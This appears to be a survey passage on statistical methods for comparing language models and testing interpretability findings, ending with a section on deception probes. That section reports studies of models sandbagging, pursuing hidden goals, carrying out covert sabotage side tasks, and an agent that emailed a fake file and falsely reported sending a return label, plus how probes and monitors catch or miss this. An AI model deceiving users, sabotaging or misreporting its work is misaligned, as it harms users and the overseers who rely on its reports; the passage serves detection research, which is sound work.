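The calibration may also remove too much. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the highest shuffled score depends on how many directions a model's activations vary in. Suppose one pair of layers has a chance level of 0.6, and another has a chance level of 0.1 and a real similarity of 0.5. The first pair sets τ at 0.6 or more, so the real similarity in the second pair is not counted. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the language models' own activations. When they calibrated only the middle layer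 or only the last layer, instead of the maximum, CKA still increased with model size. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore an open question. The shuffling still gives a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but the calibrated scores of different models may not be comparable.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, objects to the word "local". Mutual nearest neighbours differs from CKA in two ways, since it covers only short distances and ignores their exact size. To separate the two, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole cloud but still ignores exact distances. It builds each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n points with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this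 overlap also increased with capability, and all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length. Let D₁ and D₂ be the two lengths, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model. The weight is

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t)

where a smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. Across the 204 pairs, the neighbour score kept 86% of its value at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and 6% at t = 0.01. The tree score fell almost identically. The trend with capability also flattened as t became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both short and long range, much more than on distances.

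The result about distances is solid, but the one about long range is weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that the two trees share, so the tree score mostly measures nearest neighbours. That would explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and the nearest-neighbour score. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend in these links with model size.

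How close a nearest "neighbour" is depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 varied images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections and found that, with ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In the large collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model, and these are different items.

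An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the two models are certainly related. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree in a collection of any size. Part of the fall comes from scale, as Shi and colleagues argue, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer, which makes the comparison finer. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same. But the overlap between two models that take the same kind of input held up as the collection grew, so scale isn't the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models stopped rising among recent language models.

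These results suggest that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, but not that all capable models are approaching one representation. A high similarity score between two models is also no reason to assume that a safety result from one applies to the other.

### Comparing answers when activations are unavailable

All of these methods need the models' activations, which companies seldom share. Someone who can only send questions can compare answers instead. The *data kernel perspective space* represents each model as one point, based on its answers to a fixed list of questions:

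1. Ask every model the same m questions, r times each.
2. Convert every answer into a vector with a separate text encoder, and average the r vectors for each question. Each model now has a table X̄ with m rows.
3. Compute the distance between every two models, ‖X̄₁ − X̄₂‖ / √m.
4. Find points in a space of a few dimensions whose distances match these as closely as possible.

A researcher can then use ordinary statistics on the points. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, made 50 versions of Llama 2 7B by training it further on questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers. Half of the versions were trained on some data about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information. A simple classifier could identify these versions from their positions in the space. In another experiment,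 with 58 public models, when the models were asked enough questions, the toxicity of a model's nearest neighbour in the space predicted its own toxicity better than the average over all the models did.

The choice of questions matters a lot. In the first experiment, ten questions about politics and government worked about as well as 50 on unrelated topics. The method also compares only average answers. Suppose one model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, while another always answers "it depends". If the encoder puts "it depends" midway between "yes" and "no", the method gives both models the same position.

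Averages of a few answers are noisy as well. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimated positions approach the true ones if the number of repeats grows faster than the average variability of the answers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the error for a finite number of answers. To keep that limit small as more models are compared, the number of repeats has to grow faster than the square of the number of models. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer repeats may be enough in practice. Helm and colleagues asked each question only once.

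### The simulated congresspersons

The same approach can test whether one system has changed over time. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) plot each system in the space once for each date to show its path. To test for a change between two dates, they measure the distance between the system's two positions and run a permutation test that shuffles its answers between the dates.

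Bridgeford and Helm applied the test to 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each was the same language model, Ministral 8B, instructed to answer as a particular member and given access to that member's Twitter posts. They questioned all 99 at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, asking each question 25 times. For every question, the system retrieved the two most relevant posts up to that date. Since the model and the instructions stayed the same, any real change had to come from the posts.

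They expected the COVID-19 pandemic to change answers about public health, and used two other sets of questions as controls. There were 100 questions in each set:

| Questions | Correlation between size of change and closeness to April 2021 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

April 2021 is the middle of the pandemic's first two years. The correlation is Kendall's, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way.

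The control questions are the best feature of this design, because if the encoder or the members' general writing style had caused the pattern, it should also have appeared in the answers about candy. The difference between public health and general politics is less certain. The 14 dates give only 13 intervals, and a Kendall correlation over 13 points has a typical sampling error of about 0.2, so the gap of 0.17 between the two correlations could easily be chance. One p-value being below 0.05 and the other above it doesn't show that the correlations differ. A second result is stronger. The four intervals with the most extreme p-values for public health were exactly the four in the pandemic's first two years, which would have a probability of 1 in 715 if the order were random.

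The test for single systems produces too many false positives. In simulations with a cut-off of 5%, it flagged 5 to 10% of systems that had not changed. At the upper end, it would flag about ten of 99 unchanged congresspersons in each interval, instead of five. This happens because shuffling one system's answers also slightly changes the space in which the test measures distances. Asking each question more often reduces the problem. Using some of the answers to build the space and the rest to measure the change lowers the rate to about 5%, but slightly reduces the test's power. A separate test for whole groups, such as all Republicans, had about the right error rate without any correction.

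Even if the test produces too many false positives, at least some of its detections were correct, because the simulated members' answers changed on all three subjects, including candy. The system retrieved different posts, which changed the wording of the answers. Bridgeford and Helm say that the test detects a change without showing which part of a system caused it. They leave it to future work to tell harmless changes of style from important changes.

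*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) addresses a version of this problem for two questions put to one model. It treats the answers to each wording of a question as a separate distribution. Rewording a question shifts the distribution a little, so a standard test will often reject the null hypothesis even when the second question merely rewords the first. The paper proposes a wider null hypothesis. The user supplies a set of rewordings that should not count as a difference, and the test takes the variation among them into account. The data-kernel test could use a similar reference set, made of models retrained from different starting weights.

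### What a difference implies about behaviour

Two models' activations can differ even when the models behave identically, whereas any difference in their answers is a difference in behaviour. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each input, h₁ and h₂, and outputs h₁ + h₂. A second network computes 100h₁ and h₂, and its last step divides the first number by 100 before adding. The two networks give the same output for every input, but in the second, h₁ almost completely determines which inputs have nearby activations. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and vary equally in the first network, the CKA between the two networks is about 0.71 on a large sample.

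*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) works out the general case for networks whose layers only multiply and add. Many different hidden representations can implement the same function, and some encode details that the task doesn't need. In simulations, how well one network's representations predicted another's depended mainly on which type of solution each had learned, rather than on whether they computed the same function.

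Behaviour can also differ when the representations are the same. A developer could retrain only the last layer of a model so that it refuses every request, and each earlier layer would still have a CKA of exactly 1 with the same layer of the original model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but it uses a much stricter definition of representational similarity. It counts two representations as similar only if the whole input can be reconstructed equally well from either, in which case any task that depends on the input can also be done equally well from either. A high CKA or neighbour overlap doesn't establish this, and even if it did, the two models might still use the information differently.

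Suppose a developer runs the data-kernel test on an updated model and the previous version, and the low p-values are mostly for articles about chemistry. The developer would next ask both versions questions about chemistry and compare the answers. The test is less useful when it finds no low p-values, because the update may have changed only the later layers, or the documents may not cover the subject on which the model changed. Duderstadt and colleagues warn that a bias their test fails to find could give developers a false sense of security.

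## Searching many features, layers and clusters without false discoveries

A data-kernel test on 10,000 documents produces 10,000 p-values. Even if the null hypothesis is true for every document, about 500 of them will fall below 0.05, so a researcher who acts on every low p-value will mostly be acting on false positives.

Searches through sparse autoencoder features often involve thousands of tests. If a researcher tests 32,000 features for a relation with sentiment and none of them is related to it, about 1,600 will still pass a p-value cut-off of 0.05. If 500 of the features are related to sentiment and the test has 80% power, about 400 of those will pass, along with about 1,575 (5%) of the other 31,500, so nearly 80% of the findings will be false.

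### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 32,000 features, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016. The chance of any false positives is then at most 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

The Bonferroni correction reduces power. If a feature's test statistic is on average 4 standard errors from zero, a single test at 0.05 detects it about 98% of the time, but only about 21% of the time at the Bonferroni cut-off. Permutation tests also need more computation, since reaching that cut-off takes at least 639,999 shuffles.

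Someone who plans to follow up a list of features can usually tolerate a few mistakes on it. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* keeps it at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with the limit i × q/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Report that finding and all those with smaller p-values.

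With ten tests and q = 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

Rank 5 is the highest rank within its limit, so the researcher reports five findings. These include rank 4, even though it is slightly over its own limit. A Bonferroni correction would keep two findings, and an uncorrected cut-off would keep six.

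If none of the effects were real, 10 tests with a cut-off of 0.024 would produce 10 × 0.024, or 0.24, false positives on average. Five results pass this cut-off, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.041 would add a sixth finding but increase the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%.

The 5% is an average over many studies, so more than 5% of the findings in any one list can be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. A stricter version covers any correlation by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,000 tests. No correction can fix p-values that were wrong to begin with, for example because the researcher treated tokens from one document as independent.

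### The best of many layers

Researchers often report only the best layer. The probe that classified 60 of 100 statements correctly had a p-value of 0.028. If its layer was the best of 32 and the layers' scores were independent, guessing alone would produce a best score of 60 or more about 60% of the time.

The layers of a real model are correlated, so the true figure is lower, and a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests would be too strict. A permutation test can account for the correlations if it repeats the whole search in every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues did this to correct similarity scores that were inflated by searching across layers. For the 32 probes, the researcher refits all of them on each set of shuffled labels and compares the best score on the real labels with the best score from each shuffle. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlations between layers.

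An ordinary permutation test is enough if the researcher fixed the layer in advance or chose it on other data. If the researcher chose the best layer or token position on the same data, the test has to repeat that search for each permutation.

Adjusting a p-value for multiple tests doesn't correct the estimated effect size. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking the largest of several noisy estimates. When none of the true effects differed from zero, the usual 90% confidence interval around the largest estimate contained the true value in less than 1% of data sets. The accuracy of the layer that scored best is therefore worth measuring again on new statements.

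### Knockoffs

*Knockoffs* are artificial copies of features that show how often a selection method picks noise. A researcher generates them without using the labels, in such a way that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the pattern of correlations unchanged. The originals and the copies then compete in one model that predicts the labels. If β is a feature's coefficient and β̃ its copy's, the feature's score is

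W = |β| − |β̃|

For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W ≥ t. The researcher keeps the features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if 50 features have scores of at least t and 4 have scores of −t or lower, the ratio is (1 + 4)/50, or 0.1.

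In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, but the method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activity. At a target false discovery rate of 10% (q = 0.1), the procedure kept 129 features, about 13 of which would be false if the actual rate equaled the target.

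Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the active features carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The procedure doesn't support the claim about the rest, because some features that carry this information may have been too weak to detect, and this kind of regression tends to keep only one of several similar features.

The paper also cites as evidence that the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rejected ones. But the procedure selected those features for their high W, which itself raises the ratio. Even random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2 if the top quarter were selected.

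The 10% guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a bell curve, whereas sparse autoencoder features are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs. A copy that is almost never zero imitates such a feature poorly, so the true false discovery rate could be above 10%. A selected feature may also just respond to words like "dreadful", and even a randomly initialised BERT can preserve information about which words are in its input.

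### Effects of the selected features

Knockoffs test for association, but people often choose features because they want to change a model's behaviour. They may *ablate* a feature by setting its activity to zero, or *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examined how well the scores used to find features predict the effects of such edits.

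In one of their examples, two coordinates of an activation are always equal, and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising this coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing it has no effect on the output. Testing more prompts wouldn't expose the error, because the two coordinates are equal on all of them.

Someone with access to the weights can estimate the effect directly by multiplying the edit by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each coordinate:

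estimated effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with the change implied by a probe. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one autoencoder, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to choose features on 7,063 prompts, then measured effects on 1,755 other prompts.

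For the selected features, the gradient estimate was typically 3 to 5% of the change the probe implied, and in a related check, the effects of small real edits closely matched the gradient estimates. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient had predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it reads only the last token, where many of the features are never active, so it often predicts no change, which counts as wrong.

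In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

Guo and colleagues also used the gradient estimates to choose up to ten features per task. On new prompts, ablating these features changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every combination of model and task. This is partly expected, because the gradient estimates the same effect that the comparison measures. The estimates are also unreliable for large edits. For most features, steering at five times the feature's maximum activity had an effect that differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Showing that a feature changes behaviour therefore requires testing an edit of the intended size,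 however small the feature's p-value.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Another kind of false discovery can arise from a single test. Draw 200 numbers from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split them at the mean into two "clusters". The clusters' averages are about 0.80 and −0.80, and the standard deviation within each is about 0.60. A t-test for a difference between them gives

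t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

The p-value is below 10^−40, although there is only one group. The t-test assumes that the groups were chosen without looking at the numbers, but here the numbers were used to choose them. More data makes the error worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and would be nearly 190 with 20,000 numbers.

*Double dipping* means using the same data both to find a pattern and to test it. For example, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, used the standard k-means algorithm to divide text embeddings of 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two clusters. An ordinary test for a difference between the clusters gave a p-value of 8.7 × 10^−14. In simulations with no real groups, the ordinary test rejected the null hypothesis 85 to 100% of the time.

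### Sample splitting and selective inference

The simplest remedy for double dipping is *sample splitting*, looking for patterns in one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Its great advantage, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, is that the search can take any form, including a person's unrecorded browsing of plots. Related inputs, such as prompts from the same template, have to stay in the same part.

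Splitting the data leaves less for each step. In the earlier example, the feature's test statistic averages 4 standard errors from zero on all the prompts, but only 2.8 on half of them. If almost all the other 31,999 features are noise, this feature has about a 28% chance of making a shortlist of 20 on one half, and then about a 42% chance of passing a Bonferroni test for 20 features on the other half. Overall, the researcher finds it 12% of the time, compared with 21% when testing every feature on all the data.

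*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) explains that sample splitting also fails when the test compares clusters. Suppose the researcher finds the cut using 100 of the numbers from the bell curve and applies it to the other 100. The new numbers above the cut are still higher than those below it, and t is still about 13, because the researcher sorts the new numbers into clusters using the same values that the test then compares.

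*Selective inference* accounts for the fact that the clusters were chosen using the same data that are used to test them. The p-value is the probability that the cluster centres would be at least this far apart if their true means were equal, considering only data sets that would have produced the same clusters. Calculating it involves moving the two clusters together and apart along the line between their centres, and finding the distances at which the clustering algorithm would still return them. In one example, the centres are 4 units apart, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of 2.8 or more.

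For the 75 drug reviews, Chen and Gao's selective test gave a p-value of 0.14, so the split was no longer significant. Their test can still detect real groups. When they clustered 300 reviews of drugs for birth control, depression and acne, the three clusters closely matched the three conditions, and the test gave a p-value of 0.005 or less for every pair of clusters.

Selective inference can greatly reduce statistical power, however. An earlier test, from Chen and Witten's *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022), requires the variance of the data as an input. When Chen and Gao used a variance estimated from the data, the test found no significant difference between any two of the three conditions. Neufeld and colleagues write that selective confidence intervals can be extremely wide when the hypothesis was only narrowly selected, and that the method requires an exact rule for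 how the researcher chose the hypothesis.

Chen and Gao's test also assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and it needs more inputs than coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a pair of clusters would need at least 4,098 inputs between them. For the reviews, Chen and Gao first reduced the embeddings from 384 to 20 coordinates, using directions calculated from other reviews.

*Data thinning* splits each observation instead of splitting the dataset. If a number comes from a bell curve with a known standard deviation, the researcher can add random noise with the same standard deviation to make one copy and subtract that noise to make another. The two copies are independent, so the researcher can cluster with one and test with the other. According to *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026), the copies stop being independent if the assumed distribution is wrong. *Post-clustering difference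 testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of whether a variable has more than one peak, which suits the bell curve example better than comparing means.

### Finding groups of inputs on which a model fails

Sample splitting works if the test concerns something that wasn't used to form the clusters, such as whether the model answered correctly. This makes it useful when searching for *error slices*, groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly.

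Early methods clustered the embeddings of failed inputs and then described each cluster in words. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), the groups were often incoherent. Among newer methods, *AIA²* (2026) clusters embeddings together with measures of the model's errors and uncertainty. *CB-SLICE* (2026) studies models that first predict concepts a person can name. It clusters the errors by these predictions, so each group has a readable description. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) asks a person whether selected errors belong together. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, it reached competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the available labels for group membership.

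Any of these methods can find a group of inputs, but the group's failure rate in the data used to find it will usually overstate its true rate. Suppose a model fails on 10% of inputs at random, and a researcher divides 2,000 inputs into 50 clusters of 40. More than half the time, the worst cluster will have at least nine failures, a rate of 22.5% or more, even though its true rate is also 10%. The bias is even larger if the researcher used the model's errors to help form the clusters.

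A sound search would have four steps:

1. Set aside some of the inputs.
2. Cluster the rest and choose the few clusters with the highest failure rates.
3. Assign the reserved inputs to clusters by their embeddings alone, without using the model's answers.
4. Test whether each chosen cluster still has a higher failure rate than the other inputs, and correct for the number of clusters tested.

If a group passes, the model probably does fail more often on inputs of this kind, although the reason may be unclear.

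### Side effects of changing a model

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use the same separation to find out what else changes when developers modify a model. They group similar prompts, in some cases by clustering embeddings, and collect answers from the original and modified models. Within each group, they use some prompts to propose a hypothesis and others to test it.

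A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model receives the hypothesis and one answer from the second set, without being told which model wrote the answer. It scores how well the answer fits each model's description. If the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance, the hypothesis passes. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05 to all the hypotheses from each collection of prompts.

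They first tried this on a model with 36 known changes, each an instruction to adopt a certain persona. In every run, at least one hypothesis that passed described the persona correctly, even though it came from prompts about other traits. They then examined three real modifications. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs:

| Modification | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | BOLD, prompts about bias (50) | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (15) |
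|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often strayed into talking about Albania and the USSR, apparently because the edits included facts such as the capital of Albania. The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter left more blanks and made more factual errors on unrelated subjects. That effect was mild, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for telling the two models apart. The procedure confirmed none of 135 hypotheses about personas for this model, which is good evidence that it does not simply accept every hypothesis the first language model proposes.

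A hypothesis that passes the test helps tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. One that passed describes the model trained on reasoning as working step by step and being more open about its ethical limits. The step-by-step style alone might have been enough for it to pass. Pope and colleagues also summarise the hypotheses into themes, such as the edited model's greater willingness to justify harm, but they did not test these summaries separately.

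The findings also depend heavily on the prompts. Persona statements alone would not have revealed the damage from the Harry Potter training. Because the method examines typical answers, it can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts or only when someone tries to cause it.

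## Using probe scores as evidence of deception

A deceptive model may usually give the same answers as an honest one, so researchers have tried to detect deception from activations. They are mainly concerned with *strategic deception*, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is not deceptive in this sense.

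### Training a deception probe

Most recent work starts from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on the same method, which has four steps:

1. Write a simple factual statement, for example about blue whales, and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Run the model on this reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
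3. Save the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred statements, then fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model received.

The reply is the same in both runs, so the probe can't separate them by its wording. Leaving out the last five tokens removes the end of the statement, which determines whether it is true. The probe can therefore separate the runs only by how the instruction changed the activations. Its training labels record an instruction to deceive, although nobody was deceived in either run.

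To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's output over the tokens. Researchers usually set the detection threshold by scoring a large set of honest replies and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed. The share of deceptive replies above that value is the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on quite different material, such as a simulated trader hiding insider trading from a manager and *sandbagging*, which is deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They also reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't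 depend on a threshold.

A developer may have only a few confirmed cases of deception to train on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten. One of their tasks used MASK, a benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question and then pressures it to answer differently. Training on a few dishonest replies and 340 honest ones, instead of equal numbers of each, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. The share of dishonest replies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

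Tyagi and Heimersheim also trained probes to recognise spam emails. Having a language model write one or two extra examples for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but having it write ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. When they tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negative examples slightly reduced detection at the 1% rate, so "reliable" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the results. They also warn that spam is an easy concept for current models.

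### Sabotage and hidden goals

The strongest results so far come from a much larger training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a *knowing falsehood*, meaning a statement the model believes is false. In nearly all of them, the evidence is in the transcript itself, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it just used. Most end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply.

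The researchers tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the instructions included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how much the probe's score differed between the inserted answers "Yes" and "No". A language model labelled the steps that served the side task.

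The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on 628 tasks from BashArena. The best text monitors, which are language models that examine the agent's actions without its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was sometimes much wider at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The probes were also far cheaper to run.

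The negative examples in this experiment include the early steps of the same runs, before the sabotage began. This is a good control, because the probe can't have succeeded just by detecting that the agent had a hidden instruction. But the agent had still been told to carry out every act of sabotage. Vaguer questions also caused too many false alarms in long BashArena runs, so the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", but an operator might not know what to ask about.

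Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A reader can't tell from the text of a denial whether it is false, because the same words could be true of another model. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers appended a question asking whether the model had been truthful and compared the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. For these models, at least, the probe added little to the information in the output probabilities.

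One of the eight models steers users towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt marks them as enterprise customers. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. The weights are the same in both cases, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is in its free-tier persona. An audit using only free-tier prompts would have missed the goal.

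### False alarms and base rates

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is usable. Suppose 98 out of 100 honest replies score below every deceptive reply, and the other two score above all of them. The AUROC is 0.98. But to limit false alarms to one in 100, the threshold must be above the second-highest honest score, so the detector misses every deceptive reply.

*AgentDecept*, a benchmark from Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), puts agents under pressure as they do everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, then checks their reports to the user against the record of what they did. In one case, an agent couldn't open the return label it was supposed to forward, so it wrote a text file with the same file name, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The benchmark has 477 situations, and nine models gave deceptive reports at rates ranging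 from 0% to 25% of the runs that received a clear verdict.

The researchers trained probes for three types of deception. The probe for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it caught 21 of the 37 falsifications (56.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 71%). At 1%, it caught 7 (18.9%). A detector that combined all three probes did worse, catching 35.9% at the 2% rate.

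How many alarms are correct also depends on how common deception is. Let π be the share of turns that are deceptive, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one turn in 1,000 is deceptive, and that the detection rates from AgentDecept apply to single turns. Out of a million turns, 1,000 are deceptive and 999,000 are honest:

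| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 189 | 9,990 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 568 | 19,980 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |

About 3% of the alarms at the 2% threshold are correct, and a stricter threshold lowers that share because it removes a larger fraction of the correct alarms than of the false ones. For half the alarms to be correct at a detection rate of 56.8%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.06%. To show that the rate is that low, a developer would need more than 5,000 independent honest turns with no alarms.

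The table may overstate the workload. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would mean that 28% of honest runs had at least one, but then the AUROC between runs could be no higher than about 0.88. The false alarms therefore probably cluster in a few runs, where someone could review them together.

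A detector can still help select turns for closer checking even if 97% of its alarms are false. In this example, it narrows a million turns to about 20,500, and a flagged turn is 28 times as likely to be deceptive as a random one. A slower, more accurate method could then check the flagged turns. But an alarm from this detector would be very weak evidence that a particular report was deceptive.

Zhang and colleagues ran finished transcripts from Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on GLM's activations. Their results show that GLM's activations reflect signs of falsification in a transcript, but are not evidence about what was happening inside Gemini when it wrote the report.

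### What the probes respond to

The training instructions affect the AUROC of a probe of the 2025 type far more than the other choices tested. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

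Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The result could also have a less interesting explanation, that each probe picks up whatever the wording of its instruction evokes. Their own examples give some reason for concern, because the probe with the original instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson who had been told to protect Boeing's reputation. They suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

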